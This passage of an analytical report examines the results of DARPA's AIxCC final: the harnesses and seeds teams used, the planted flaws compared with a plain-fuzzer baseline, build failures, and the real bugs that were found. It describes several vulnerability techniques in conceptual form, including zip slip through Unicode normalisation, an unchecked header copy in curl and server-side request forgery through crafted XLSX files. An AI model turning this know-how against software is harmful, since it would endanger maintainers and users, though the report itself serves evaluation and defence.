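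The format also let teams collect seed inputs in advance. Five of the seven did so, mostly from OSS-Fuzz, ClusterFuzz (the Google system that runs OSS-Fuzz's fuzzers) or GitHub. Their systems then had to pick the seeds that suited each challenge's harnesses. Theori's system ran the candidates and ranked them by how much code they reached. Others compared harness names or asked a language model which format a harness expected. 42-b3yond-6ug had sorted its collection by file type, so it could still supply suitable seeds, such as PDFs, for an unknown project.

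A collection of PDFs or pictures would be just as useful for testing software outside the contest, but other seeds work only with a particular harness. For example, curl's developers have published a harness that reads typed records, and seeds made of those records are useful only if the contest uses that harness.

The advantage may have been more direct in at least one case. Another planted flaw in *Littoral Bonsai* reimplements a bug that OSS-Fuzz once reported in systemd, and 42-b3yond-6ug's collection held inputs that had triggered published vulnerabilities in projects of this kind. An input that crashed the original might come close to crashing the copy, although there is no evidence that a team found the flaw this way.

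### What the organisers withheld

DARPA kept the choice of projects secret until the round began. The organisers had left the project list in AIxCC's edition of OSS-Fuzz unchanged, so it did not reveal which projects they had chosen. The systems also had no information about how many flaws a challenge contained or which harness led to them.

The secrecy was not complete. The final followed three unscored practice rounds. The organisers had used curl in those rounds, so they decided against a full scan of it in the final. AIxCC also lists a June practice challenge with the harnesses of Commons Compress, a Java library for compressed files that reappeared in the final. The flaw planted in that challenge has the same label and categories as one in the final, so teams may have seen it before.

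During the round, systems could reach only the organisers' server, approved language models, and whatever they had to download to build and run the harnesses, so they could not search the web for a bug report or a published fix. Most of the planted flaws were new. Zhang and colleagues say the organisers wrote them by hand, using old flaws as inspiration, partly so that a model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

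DARPA also prohibited systems from carrying copies of the original public projects and comparing them with the challenge code to find the organisers' changes. Teams risked disqualification for doing this, for trying to recognise the organisers' programming style, or for training a model to serve as a lookup table of likely projects and their flaws.

### Why the organisers supplied harnesses

Supplying harnesses let the organisers score the final automatically. One system produced over 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, and a computer can replay those without human review. Reports without a crashing input would have needed human judgement. Stenberg mentions that a commercial tool had recently reported more than 600 potential issues to curl's developers. To score seven such lists for each of 48 challenges, the organisers would have had to settle thousands of disputes over which issues were real.

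The organizers also wanted the contest to resemble the work of maintainers. Challenges started from events on GitHub, and points depended on how much a submission would help a developer. Teams lost points for wrong reports, because these waste maintainers' time. The contest closely resembles the work of maintainers whose project already uses OSS-Fuzz, because they have a build script and harnesses to give to a system like those in the contest.

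The organisers' remaining reason for using OSS-Fuzz was to reduce their own workload, which had been heavy in the semifinal. Most of the builds and harnesses already existed there, so the organisers could reuse them, but a system given unprepared software has to produce its own.

The stated ambitions went beyond what the final tested. When it announced the scoring guide, DARPA (2025) said it intended the systems to be able to analyse "any open source or private code base" after the contest. Trail of Bits wrote that the winner would prove it could immediately scale to securing the open-source ecosystem. A company's private code may have no OSS-Fuzz setup, and no scored challenge required a system to create one. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom are from the company that helped run the final, say a future contest should add tasks such as generating harnesses and handling arbitrary build systems.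 The organisers did include five challenges without harnesses, but awarded no points for them.

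## Planted vulnerabilities: the finalists against a plain fuzzer

DARPA first announced that the finalist systems had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities, or 77%. It now gives the total as 63, which makes the same 54 finds 86%. According to DARPA's editor's note, the competition's administrator reviewed the list and lowered the total, but the note doesn't identify the seven flaws removed. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the competition's database, also count 63.

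The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. In one place, DARPA mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

In the semifinal, teams found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 25%. Better systems and language models probably account for much of the rise in the final. But the final also had far larger budgets and no Linux kernel, and the organisers meant some of its flaws to be easy to find.

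### The baseline

Zhang and colleagues later tested how hard the 63 flaws were to find with a plain fuzzer that used no language model. Several copies ran in parallel on the same harness and shared the inputs that reached new code. The researchers fuzzed each harness three times, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours each time. This took 8,906 CPU hours in total, equivalent to about 93 full six-hour runs.

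The plain fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%). The finalists found 22 that it missed, which leaves seven that neither found.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the plain fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the finalists | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Together with DARPA's total of 54, these figures imply that the finalists and the plain fuzzer found 32 of the same flaws, and that the fuzzer found two that the finalists missed. Zhang and colleagues mostly blame infrastructure, including unusual builds, for cases where a finalist system missed a flaw that plain fuzzing could find.

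By the same arithmetic, the finalists' success rate was 90–95% in C and 70–78% in Java, depending on which languages those two flaws were in. DARPA called the rates in the two languages similar. The plain fuzzer's rates differed much more, at 75% in C and 17% in Java. Most of the C flaws were memory errors, which sanitizers readily catch. Triggering many of the Java flaws requires an input with a particular meaning, such as a file name that leads outside the intended folder, and random changes rarely produce one.

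### How fair the comparison is

The researchers ran the plain fuzzer only on harnesses they knew could reach a planted flaw, information the finalist systems didn't have. In a full scan of Wireshark or systemd, which have 47 harnesses each, a system would have needed 752 cores to give every harness 16. One six-hour run for every harness in all 48 challenges would have taken about 75,000 CPU hours, more than eight times what the whole baseline used. So 34 is probably more than the plain fuzzer would have found under contest conditions with the same computing time.

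Knowing the right harness helped most in full scans of large projects. Some projects had only one harness, so there was nothing to choose, and in a delta scan a system could often tell from the changed lines which harness to use.

The plain fuzzer also ran in a laboratory, where someone could presumably restart it if it failed. The finalist systems had to run for six days without help while building projects, writing patches and checking them. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems both stopped working partway through the round.

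In other ways the comparison favours the finalists. Each run of the plain fuzzer lasted at most six hours, while full scans lasted twelve. More importantly, the 54 finds combine the results of seven systems, each with its own budget. The study's submission counts and accuracy rates give the number of correct PoVs for each team, excluding duplicates. These numbers may include some real bugs as well as planted ones.

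| Team | How its system looked for flaws | Correct PoVs | PoV points in C | PoV points in Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many kinds of fuzzing and language-model agents | 43 | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing, with language models writing seeds | 41 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Theori | Language-model agents investigating suspected bugs, plus fuzzing | 34 | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzing, with language models writing seeds and PoVs | 28 | 31.0 | 21.3 |
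| Fuzzing Brain | Language models writing PoVs, with simple fuzzing alongside | 28 | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Shellphish | A system of 53 components using most known techniques | 28 | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with language models writing seeds | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

No single system found more than 43 of the 63 planted flaws (68%), so someone who installs one should not expect the 86% that DARPA reports. Four of the seven had fewer correct PoVs than the plain fuzzer's 34. Crashes partly explain the lower counts. Lacrosse's system ran out of resources after producing its 1,200 PoVs for one flaw, and Team Atlanta's did not work on Apache POI at all. Zhang and colleagues consider the Java scores more meaningful because the organisers released nearly all the Java flaws early, when most systems were still running.

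All seven finalist systems included parallel fuzzing, so for many of the 32 flaws that both sides found, a finalist may have used much the same method as the baseline.

### The 22 additional finds

Some of the flaws that the plain fuzzer missed are obvious from reading the code. In one curl challenge, the organisers added code that copies the value of a web server's `X-Powered-By` header into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. A server can trigger the flaw by sending a longer value. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, showed the code in *AIxCC curl details* and called the curl flaws "rather straight forward". He suspected many current tools would find them, though he had not looked closely at the challenges for other projects.

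The plain fuzzer does not read the code, so it had to alter bytes until an otherwise acceptable response contained that exact header name followed by a long enough value. It failed to do this in three runs. A language model that has read the diff can write the header directly.

It still has to get the header to curl through the harness, packed into the same typed records as in the DICT example. A wrong length in one record can spoil everything after it. This format is part of the harness, not curl, so the harness was also one of the obstacles in these challenges. A system could learn the format by reading the harness's source code, as Google (2024) had suggested.

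AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2* describes a harder flaw in curl, involving an invented protocol in which the server must send four fixed responses before curl reaches the faulty line and crashes. An easier version, which needed only one response, is not among the 63 scored flaws. If a fuzzer guessed the first response, it might keep that input because it ran new code, but it would still need the other three, each in a proper record. A model could copy all four from the source code, but it first had to work out how curl reached that code. Curl makes the call through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to run, so searching for the function's name doesn't show where the call happens. Only one team scored a PoV, and two scored patches.

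File formats cause similar trouble for a plain fuzzer. AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Delta* covers a change to Apache POI that reads additional properties from Excel's XLSX files. A malicious file can make the program contact an address of the attacker's choice, a flaw called server-side request forgery. An XLSX file is a ZIP archive of XML documents, so changing a few random bytes will usually damage the archive or the XML, and parsing will fail before the new code runs. The flaw's creator expected it to be easy to find with static analysis but not with fuzzing, and the PoV to be fairly hard to make. A system could make one by writing a script that builds a valid spreadsheet with the address in the right place. Four teams scored at least one PoV in this challenge, which also contained a second flaw in the same feature.

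The PDF library PDFBox had a comparable flaw that could be triggered only by a PDF with an embedded form in XFA, an XML format. AIxCC's *Lemon Aquarium* lists six harnesses for PDFBox, including `DomXfaParserFuzzer`. A system that read the list would at least have had reason to try XFA.

In other cases, the program converts the input before using it. AIxCC's *Forget Midnight* describes a flaw in Commons Compress that allows a "zip slip", in which an archive contains a file with a name like `../../settings` and the program writes it outside the intended folder. The planted code checks for such names only before it normalises the text. Normalisation replaces unusual Unicode characters with ordinary equivalents. For example, a single character that looks like two dots becomes two full stops, and a wide slash becomes a normal one. A name written with these characters passes the check and then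 turns into one that the check would have rejected.

This defeats a trick fuzzers use to handle magic values. A fuzzer that detected the program comparing part of a name with `..` could copy those two characters into the input, but the check would then reject the name. The organisers thought the repair would be straightforward and the hard part was knowing which characters to use. A language model may well have learned this in training.

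A related flaw in the same library was easier for the finalists. Zhang and colleagues describe it as involving URL encoding. Five teams scored PoVs and five scored patches, according to AIxCC's *movie* page. The page also lists the challenge under the third practice round, so teams may have seen it before.

### The effect of knowing what changed

The finalists found 22 planted flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Fifteen were among the 30 planted in delta scans (half), and seven were among the 33 planted in full scans (about a fifth).

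A likely reason is that a diff of a few hundred lines narrows down where a language model has to look. Zhang and colleagues say that the systems could analyse the changed code and directly write an input that triggers the vulnerability. The plain fuzzer did not use the diff. The model would lose this advantage in an ordinary search of an old codebase, where nobody knows which lines are suspect.

But the organisers also put several groups of easily fuzzed flaws into full scans. The plain fuzzer found most of those, which left fewer for the finalists to add. The difference between a half and a fifth therefore probably overstates how much the diffs helped.

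One of the seven additional finds from full scans was a real flaw that nobody had planted. The organisers came across it while preparing the Apache POI challenge, when they looked for mistakes they had seen in similar libraries. A developer tool in POI extracts the contents of OLE2 files, an older Office format, and uses the file names inside them without checking where they lead. AIxCC notes that no language model could have memorised this flaw. The organisers counted it among the 63, and at least one finalist system found it, but the plain fuzzer had not.

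That comes closer to finding a zero-day than most of the planted flaws do. But POI had 17 harnesses, and the organisers also sent every team a correct static-analysis report that pointed to this flaw. They did the same for at least one other of the 22 flaws, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. The published results don't show whether the successful teams had already found these flaws when the reports arrived.

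### What neither side found

The two C flaws that neither side found are both in curl's series of invented protocols. One is in the scrambled exchange, where a system had to work out every reply in advance. For the other, a system had to encrypt data with AES, a standard cipher, using a key in the source code, and then encode the result as text. AIxCC labelled the second flaw "maniac" in difficulty and intended it as an extreme test of reasoning and tool use.

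Zhang and colleagues say that language models kept inventing wrong results for these calculations and needed tools to check them. This is a little surprising, since most of the systems had their models write Python scripts to produce inputs, and a short script can do AES encryption by calling a library. The models could presumably have solved the problem this way.

The five unsolved Java flaws include some in PDFBox, where six flaws shared a single harness for extracting text. Four of them make the program run for too long and two make it use too much memory. Once a fuzzer finds one slow input, many of its later inputs run into the same problem, and it makes little progress towards the other flaws. Timeouts are also hard to tell apart because, unlike memory errors, they don't produce a clear report of where something went wrong. A system could have patched the first flaw and kept fuzzing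 the repaired program, but none tried this.

### systemd and the problem of duplicates

The full scan of systemd came with 47 harnesses and four planted flaws. AIxCC calls all four "trivially fuzzable" and says they were meant to test whether a system could sort out the resulting crashes and fix the real causes.

| Flaw | Harnesses that can trigger it | What the organisers wanted to test |
|---|---|---|
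| Wrong position when reading a device rule | `fuzz-udev-rule-parse-value` | Whether the system finds the one repair that a maintainer would accept |
| Backdoor in the code for the log catalogue | `fuzz-catalog` | Whether the system removes confusing code that serves no purpose |
| Double free in a list of conditions | `fuzz-link-parser`, `fuzz-netdev-parser`, `fuzz-network-parser`, `fuzz-unit-file` | Whether the system recognises one flaw behind different crashes |
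| Double free caused by a shared memory function | `fuzz-systemctl-parse-argv`, `fuzz-time-util` | Whether the system repairs the function and not just one place that uses it |

A double free happens when a program releases the same piece of memory twice. The mistake could be in the first release, the second, or a function that should have marked the memory as released, so the location of the crash doesn't show which code is wrong.

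If a system runs all 47 harnesses, gets crashes from the eight in the table, and counts each harness's crashes as a separate flaw, it will report eight flaws instead of four. This mistake is easy to make with the third flaw, because in `fuzz-unit-file` it triggers an assertion (a check the developers wrote into the program) and so produces a different kind of crash report. If the system instead treats all double frees as one flaw, it will report three flaws and lose the points for the fourth.

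Submitting several PoVs for the same bug did little harm to a team's score, because duplicates did not count as inaccurate. But a system that submitted a separate patch for every crash risked a penalty, so four of the seven teams had their systems find the smallest set of patches that stopped all the known crashes.

The organisers wrote that every competitor could generate crashing inputs for all four flaws, but only five teams scored a PoV and three scored a patch. In at least one case, the fuzzing may have succeeded without earning points. The double free in the shared memory function appears only when the same input runs a second time. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, while some systems ran an input once and discarded a valid PoV when it caused no crash.

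The repairs were hard for the reasons the organisers expected. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code. For the shared memory function, some of the agents' patches corrected the pointer where the program crashed but left the function itself faulty. One patch stopped the program from releasing the memory, which replaced the double free with a memory leak. Some finalist systems repaired the flaw correctly.

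A PoV in this challenge is weak evidence that a system can find hidden flaws. It shows that the system could build a large project, run dozens of harnesses and keep track of their output. Those abilities would help a maintainer whose fuzzers already report more crashes than anyone can read, and the patches are some evidence of how well the system identified the causes. But the challenge can't show whether the system could have found the vulnerable code without the harnesses.

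Shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, is a similar case. Its five planted flaws are the same mistake at five places in one large function, and systems that grouped crashes by function could not tell them apart. These two projects account for nine of the 40 C flaws, so the C totals depend noticeably on flaws that the organisers expected ordinary fuzzing to find. The C totals also depend on how the organisers counted. If they had treated the shadowsocks flaws as one, the final would have had 59 planted vulnerabilities.

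### How much the harness contributed

On one reading of these results, much of the success in finding the planted flaws came from the harness. With the right harness, a plain fuzzer with no understanding of the code found more than half of them, and three-quarters of those in C. A fuzzer was bound to find some of them. AIxCC's *Parserama* challenge recreates a real mistake in the image library libexif that OSS-Fuzz had caught immediately and the developer had fixed the next day. Six of the seven teams scored a PoV for it.

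42-b3yond-6ug's results support this reading too. Its system relied mainly on fuzzing and program analysis, used language models only in supporting roles such as writing seeds, and spent about $1,100 on them in the final. It still had the second-highest number of correct PoVs. According to slides AIxCC showed at the award ceremony, all the teams together spent $359,000, only $82,000 of it on language models.

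The other reading is that language models helped find flaws by understanding the code once a harness existed. This explains the Java results much better. The plain fuzzer had a suitable harness for each of the 23 Java flaws and found four. The finalists found 14 more, so something other than the harness must account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit the language models, because most teams improved on plain fuzzing but only a few had substantially improved the fuzzers themselves.

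Their best evidence is Fuzzing Brain, an academic team whose system combined basic parallel fuzzing with language models that wrote PoVs. It had no seeds collected before the contest and no improved fuzzing engine, but it found several flaws that the plain fuzzer missed and had the second-highest Java score. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published shortly before the results, reports that about 90% of the team's PoVs came from direct reasoning by the models.

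Nobody has tested this by removing the language models from the finalist systems and running them again. The other teams differed from the baseline in several ways at once. Five had collected seeds in advance, and Team Atlanta and Shellphish had improved the Java sanitizers, which could help in the language where the gap was largest. Zhang and colleagues include organisers and competitors, who have some interest in a favourable result, although the figures they report for the plain fuzzer do not make the finalists look good.

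The two readings are compatible. In C, good harnesses and ordinary fuzzing account for most of the flaws the finalists found, and language models probably found a few more that required a particular message or header to trigger. In Java, the models seem to account for most of the finalists' advantage over a plain fuzzer.

Under either reading, the results are weak evidence about software without a harness, because both sides always had one. The plain fuzzer could not have started without it. The language models used it to work out the input format and check whether their inputs worked, so even the 22 additional finds relied on code that someone else had written. A model that can work out curl's record format might also be able to write a harness for curl. Researchers could measure this by removing the harnesses for the 63 flaws and running the same systems again, but neither the contest nor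 the study included such a test.

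## Failures when a project's build was unusual

Every scored challenge in the final came with a working build, but a few projects differed from the usual OSS-Fuzz pattern. These projects were the closest the contest came to testing how much the systems depended on a standard setup. In these projects, Zhang and colleagues found several planted flaws that their plain fuzzer triggered but finalist systems missed.

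### How a working build could still fail

A system that only ran the organisers' build commands should have had few unexpected build problems. But four of the seven teams had added their own fuzzers for C projects, and many fuzzers need a specially compiled copy of the program, so these teams' systems had to alter builds that their developers had never seen.

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how Atlantis-C, the component of Team Atlanta's system for C projects, compiled each project in seven versions, including three for different fuzzers, one to measure coverage, and one to steer a fuzzer towards chosen lines of code. For some versions, the system only had to run OSS-Fuzz's helper program with different settings. Others needed deeper changes, and the system sometimes skipped the helper and ran the build environment directly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that skipping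 the helper could break a build, because it departs from the build process that OSS-Fuzz supports.

The team planned for such failures. Atlantis-C switched to a more stable fuzzer if its fastest one aborted more than ten times in a 20-minute period, and if necessary it switched to libFuzzer, the engine the organisers had designed the challenges for. A separate component, Atlantis-Multilang, ran alongside it and stayed much closer to the standard build. In C projects, 76 of Atlantis-Multilang's PoVs passed the organisers' first check, against 18 from Atlantis-C. This is consistent with a cautious approach to the build being more effective, but Atlantis-Multilang also used language models more heavily, which could explain some of the difference.

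### Harnesses in an unfamiliar form

libavif, a library for AVIF images, had eight harnesses made with a framework called FuzzTest. Any fuzzing engine can call an ordinary harness by its fixed name. With FuzzTest, a developer writes something closer to a normal software test, and the framework starts the fuzzer itself. AOMedia, the industry group behind libavif, notes that its OSS-Fuzz setup automatically picks up every FuzzTest test in the project's list of tests. This is convenient for the developers, but a system that tries to attach its own fuzzer to the usual function will not find one. According to Zhang and colleagues, it broke the start-up of finalist systems.

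The harness files also looked different in one of the two libavif challenges. All eight together take up 2.4 KB, far too little for compiled programs, so they are presumably short scripts that start a shared program and name the test to run.

The planted flaw was in colour-conversion code. AIxCC's *Redwood Fog* explains that the new code spreads excess colour across two-by-two pixel blocks. In an extreme case it fails to check where the image ends, so an image with an odd width or height can make the code write outside its memory. The organisers expected a language model to spot the mistake easily, but thought it would be hard to create an input that causes a crash, because the input needs a very specific pattern across the whole image.

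No team scored a PoV. The harness format is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the input, because the plain fuzzer started properly and triggered the flaw without any information about images. However, it had the advantage of running only on the right harness.

One team did score a patch. It earned 5.34 of a possible 6 points, so under the scoring formula it arrived within about 80 minutes. Three systems could submit patches without a PoV, but Fuzzing Brain's waited until halfway through the six hours to do so and Lacrosse's until the last half hour, so the patch probably came from Theori's. If so, Theori's system identified the flaw well enough to repair it, even though no team could demonstrate it.

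No team scored on the other libavif challenge either, but that result is less informative because there may have been nothing to find. The challenge, AIxCC's *Popular Cucumber*, covers the changes between two real releases, with the same kind of harness and no planted flaw.

PDFBox caused a related problem because its build downloads its own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer. OSS-Fuzz's standard Java environment already contains Jazzer, and some teams had prepared modified versions. Team Atlanta, for example, had connected Jazzer to a different fuzzing engine. PDFBox's harnesses used the downloaded copy and bypassed the tools the teams had installed.

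Despite this, five teams scored at least one PoV in the full scan of PDFBox, and the organisers' notes suggest another reason for some of the misses. Four of the planted flaws involved an old font format inside PDFs. Tim Allison, who created the flaws, could make crashing files for most of them fairly easily with a custom harness and a custom seed corpus, but AIxCC supplied neither to the teams. He expected one flaw to be very difficult to find by fuzzing with the supplied harnesses. The obstacle was that the harness reached the font code only through a whole PDF. A system could perhaps have written a narrower harness for the font code, then put any crashing font into a PDF for the official harness.

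### Wireshark's size

Wireshark's harnesses were unusual only in their size. Its build produces 47 harnesses of 455 MB each, or about 21 GB in total. Zhang and colleagues report that this could use up a machine's disk or memory.

The last phase of the round made the problem worse because the organisers released six Wireshark delta scans together. A single build of each would fill about 125 GB. A system that compiled every project in several versions would need several times as much, unless it shared or deleted files. The teams had enough money for larger machines, but their systems had to detect when larger machines were needed.

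Some builds were also slow. One took about eight minutes on a 128-core machine with 512 GB of memory, but could take up to half an hour on the 32-core machines where Atlantis wrote its patches. The team had limited patching to half an hour per flaw so that the system could handle dozens of challenges at once. In one Wireshark challenge, the build used up most of that time and Atlantis produced no patch. One of its patching agents repaired the same flaw when Zhang and colleagues later ran it in a laboratory.

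Few teams did well on Wireshark, although the organisers had meant most of its flaws to be easy to fuzz. Three teams scored a PoV in the full scan (AIxCC, *cold double*), and at least four of the six delta scans had only one scoring team (AIxCC, *brown eyebrow*, *greeting forecast*, *uncertainty sail* and *value trail*). Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems had stopped working before the delta scans began, so the size of the build explains only part of these low numbers.

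### Crashes that the systems did not recognise

In two other projects, a system could run an input that triggered the flaw and still conclude that nothing was wrong.

The first was dav1d, the video decoder. AIxCC's *CVE-2024-1580* describes the challenge as a copy of the code from just before the developers fixed a flaw reported by Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers. When the decoder divides work among several threads, a calculation can produce a number too large for its variable, which is a signed integer overflow. AddressSanitizer does not report the overflow itself, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does if the build includes it.

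Trail of Bits' system was the only one to handle this correctly. It earned 11.89 of a possible 12 points for the PoV, the patch and a bonus for linking them. To score that high, it must have submitted the PoV within about 13 minutes and the patch within about 18, in a challenge that lasted 12 hours. So this flaw did not require a long search or an exceptional model. The other systems had the same harness and 12 hours, and most probably failed because they checked their inputs with the wrong sanitizer. The harness may also have caused some trouble, because its file is only 910 bytes long and is presumably another script that starts the real program.

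The second was the systemd flaw that crashes only on a repeated run. The shared function that systemd uses to release memory should also clear the variable that points to that memory, but the planted change left the old address in place. Presumably, the first run of an input releases the memory and keeps the address, and the second run releases the same memory again.

A fuzzer calls the harness many times without restarting the program, so it can trigger this crash during normal fuzzing. A system would then save the input and replay it in a fresh copy of the program to confirm the crash. If it replayed the input only once, the program didn't crash, and the system discarded a valid PoV. The check was reasonable because irreproducible PoVs lowered a team's accuracy, but the organisers' repeated replays would have shown the crash.

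### What the teams had already run into

The teams had spent months fixing similar problems. lkmidas writes that in the first practice round, one change to a C project used features from C23, a recent version of the language. 42-b3yond-6ug's tool for tracing paths through the code relied on an older compiler that did not support those features. The team moved to a newer compiler, but it represented pointers differently, so they also had to devise a new way to work out which functions call which.

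Something in 42-b3yond-6ug's system also broke whenever the organisers changed the OSS-Fuzz base image or the way they built the projects, and repairs took a day or two. Only about 80 of the bugs in the team's practice collection were usable, partly because some projects would not build in the contest's version of the OSS-Fuzz environment, even though they already had build scripts.

Team Atlanta's worst problem came from folder names. The rules prohibited patches that changed a harness, so the team's code blocked changes to any file with "fuzz" in its path. This worked until the last test before the deadline, when the organisers put the projects in folders whose names began with "ossfuzz" and the system produced no patches. *Atlantis Infrastructure* reports that the team noticed the mistake only a few hours before the final submission and fixed it within an hour. Team Atlanta says none of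 the projects in the final had such a name.

### Failures with other causes

Some breakdowns in the final had nothing to do with unusual projects. Zhang and colleagues mention several that would distort the results if counted as build failures.

| Team | What went wrong in the final | Connection with the build |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | The system was unavailable for both Apache POI challenges | Unclear; a bug in the system |
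| Trail of Bits | No activity after the third of seven phases | None known |
| Theori | No activity after the fourth phase, and possible trouble with Wireshark | Unclear |
| Shellphish | A configuration problem | Unclear |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A bug in the code that submitted patches | None |
| Lacrosse | The system ran out of resources | None |

Apache POI's setup must have been possible to handle, since AIxCC records five teams with a scoring PoV in the full scan and four in the delta scan. Team Atlanta had the most reliable system in the contest but still lost the whole project.

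### Engineering or capability

Zhang and colleagues regard the build problems as "trivial yet critical obstacles" rather than gaps in the systems' ability to detect flaws. The cases above mostly support this view. A plain fuzzer with no language model found the flaws in libavif, dav1d and systemd. Trail of Bits' system needed only minutes for dav1d, and another system repaired libavif's flaw without a PoV. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

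The researchers usually could not establish why a system had missed a particular flaw, because the teams' logs were incomplete and often out of order, and each system combined several techniques. The evidence that an unusual build caused failures is strong for dav1d, where only the system that dealt with the right sanitizer succeeded. It is much weaker for PDFBox, where most teams scored despite the unusual build.

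One could also reply to the whole argument that getting an unfamiliar project to build is part of finding its flaws unaided, since a system that cannot get the program to run will miss flaws it could otherwise find. In the final, somebody had already made every project build, and systems still failed because of one unexpected detail. Software that nobody has prepared may have many such details and no working script to start from. Zhang and colleagues seem to accept at least some of this, since they want a future contest to test it.

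Zhang and colleagues are probably right that build failures are weak evidence of how well a system searches once it has a working harness. But the failures do count against a system on unprepared software, where it would have to get a harness working before it could search.

These failures are still a poor guide to how often a system would fail with its own setup, because some of them arose only from having to use someone else's. A system that wrote its own harnesses could use the ordinary format for libavif and would not have to produce 47 harnesses for Wireshark. It would still have to compile Wireshark, choose the right sanitizers and replay its crashes properly.

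The failures are also better evidence of what the teams' programmers had anticipated than of what a language model could work out. Atlantis, for instance, compiled projects and switched between fuzzers by fixed rules. When a harness failed to start, a person could have read the error message and tried something else, but the teams had to submit their systems before the round and could not change them afterwards. They were also limited to the models available in mid-2025. Atlantis sent most of its requests to OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, while Trail of Bits mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and versions of GPT-4.1. A newer model that can run the build, read the errors and edit the script might get past many of these obstacles, but the final did not test that.

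## The previously unknown bugs found in the final

While searching for planted flaws, the finalist systems also triggered crashes from bugs that the organisers had not planted. These bugs are the contest's most direct evidence about finding zero-days. The systems still had supplied builds and harnesses, but nobody had designed these bugs to be reachable from a harness. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the bugs were security flaws and whether anyone had fuzzed the same code before.

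### Three published totals

| Total | Source | Languages | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | DARPA, August 2025 | 6 in C, 12 in Java | Real flaws known when the winners were announced |
| 25 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 10 in C, 15 in Java | Distinct real flaws, in 10 projects |
| 27 | Woeste, after disclosure | Not given | Candidate issues that outside engineers reproduced |

The first total came about five weeks after the scored round, and Carney wrote in the award ceremony slides that more information would follow once disclosure was complete. Zhang and colleagues had the competition's database and more time, and counted four more flaws in C and three more in Java. The last total comes from the people who prepared the bugs for disclosure. It is the number of issues they could reproduce, including some that turned out not to be security flaws.

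Nobody has published a reconciliation of the three figures. Deduplication could easily account for the difference between 25 and 27, since it was hard even for the planted flaws in systemd and shadowsocks-libev, where the organisers knew the right answer.

The organisers' other correction, which lowered the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, doesn't explain the rise from 18 to 25 previously unknown bugs. Both numbers changed by seven, but the number of planted flaws found stayed at 54. If seven flaws that the systems had found had moved from the planted list to the previously unknown list, that number should have fallen too.

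At least one of the original 18 was not strictly a zero-day. DARPA says that maintainers discovered and patched one of the six C flaws in parallel. Carney's slides list "1 replay - SystemD" among the same six, "replay" being the organisers' word for a flaw that repeats a known one. This is probably the same bug.

Such a case is unsurprising because the contest used out-of-date copies of the projects. Its copy of systemd came from 13 December 2024, more than six months before the round began, so any bug the maintainers fixed in between was still in the copy. Other copies were far older. Zhang and colleagues list a version of Log4j from 2013 and versions of libexif from 2021 and 2022. Finding an old bug in one of these still took real work, because the systems could not look up the fix online, but the maintainers would have learned nothing from the discovery.

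A few of the 63 "planted" flaws were real bugs, like the one in Apache POI's file-extraction tool, so a system that found one of them added to the total for planted flaws instead of the total for real bugs.

### What kinds of bugs they were

Many of the 25 flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list are memory exhaustion, stack overflow or signed integer overflow bugs. A few are memory-safety errors, including buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark. An attacker could do much more with some of these flaws than with others.

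| Type | What goes wrong | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory exhaustion | A small input makes the program ask for an enormous amount of memory | The program stops or slows down |
| Stack overflow | Deeply nested input makes a function call itself until there is no room for another call | The program, or the task it was doing, stops |
| Signed integer overflow | The result of a calculation is too large for its variable | Often nothing, unless the program then uses the result as a size or a position in memory |
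| Buffer overflow | The program reads or writes outside the memory it set aside | Reading can reveal private data; writing can corrupt data and sometimes let the attacker run code |

The second type, a stack overflow, means only that the program has run out of stack space. It is easy to confuse with a stack-based buffer overflow, which is much more dangerous.

Whether a crash matters depends on where the program runs. If a hospital's server reads files that strangers upload, a file that crashes the server could interrupt everyone else's work, but someone who opens the same file on a laptop loses only a few minutes. The contest's harnesses tested a library without the application around it, so their results could not show which of these situations applied.

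Java prevents most memory errors, so when a fuzzer crashes a Java library, the library has usually run out of a resource or thrown an unexpected exception. This probably explains some of the mix of flaw types, since 15 of the 25 flaws were in Java code.

Memory exhaustion is also common in the kind of software the contest used. Tim Allison, who created the planted flaws in Apache POI, says in his notes on AIxCC's full scan of the project that older Microsoft formats are full of places where a program reads a length from the file and then allocates that much memory. POI's developers had once gone through their code and added limits wherever they saw this. Allison planted a new instance and expected fuzzing to find it easily. A real one that the developers had missed might be just as easy to find if a harness reached it.

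The integer overflows are harder to judge because the sanitizer reports them all in the same way, whatever their consequences. The flaw in dav1d was an integer overflow that Google's Project Zero had considered worth reporting. In other code, the same kind of error might produce a wrong number that the program never uses for anything important.

The buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark come closest to what most people imagine when they hear "zero-day", because both programs process data that other people send over a network. But a PoV shows only that an input crashes the harness. Zhang and colleagues withhold the details of the real flaws, partly because maintainers had not yet patched them all, so outsiders can't work out how serious the overflows were.

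In his slides, Carney answered the objection that many of these were merely bugs by adapting a remark about magic by the magician Teller. He argued that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug that someone has spent more time on than anyone would reasonably expect. He has a point, since attackers have often turned crashes that looked harmless into something worse. That is a reason to fix the bugs, but it doesn't show that attackers would have succeeded with any of these 25.

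### What happened when the bugs were disclosed

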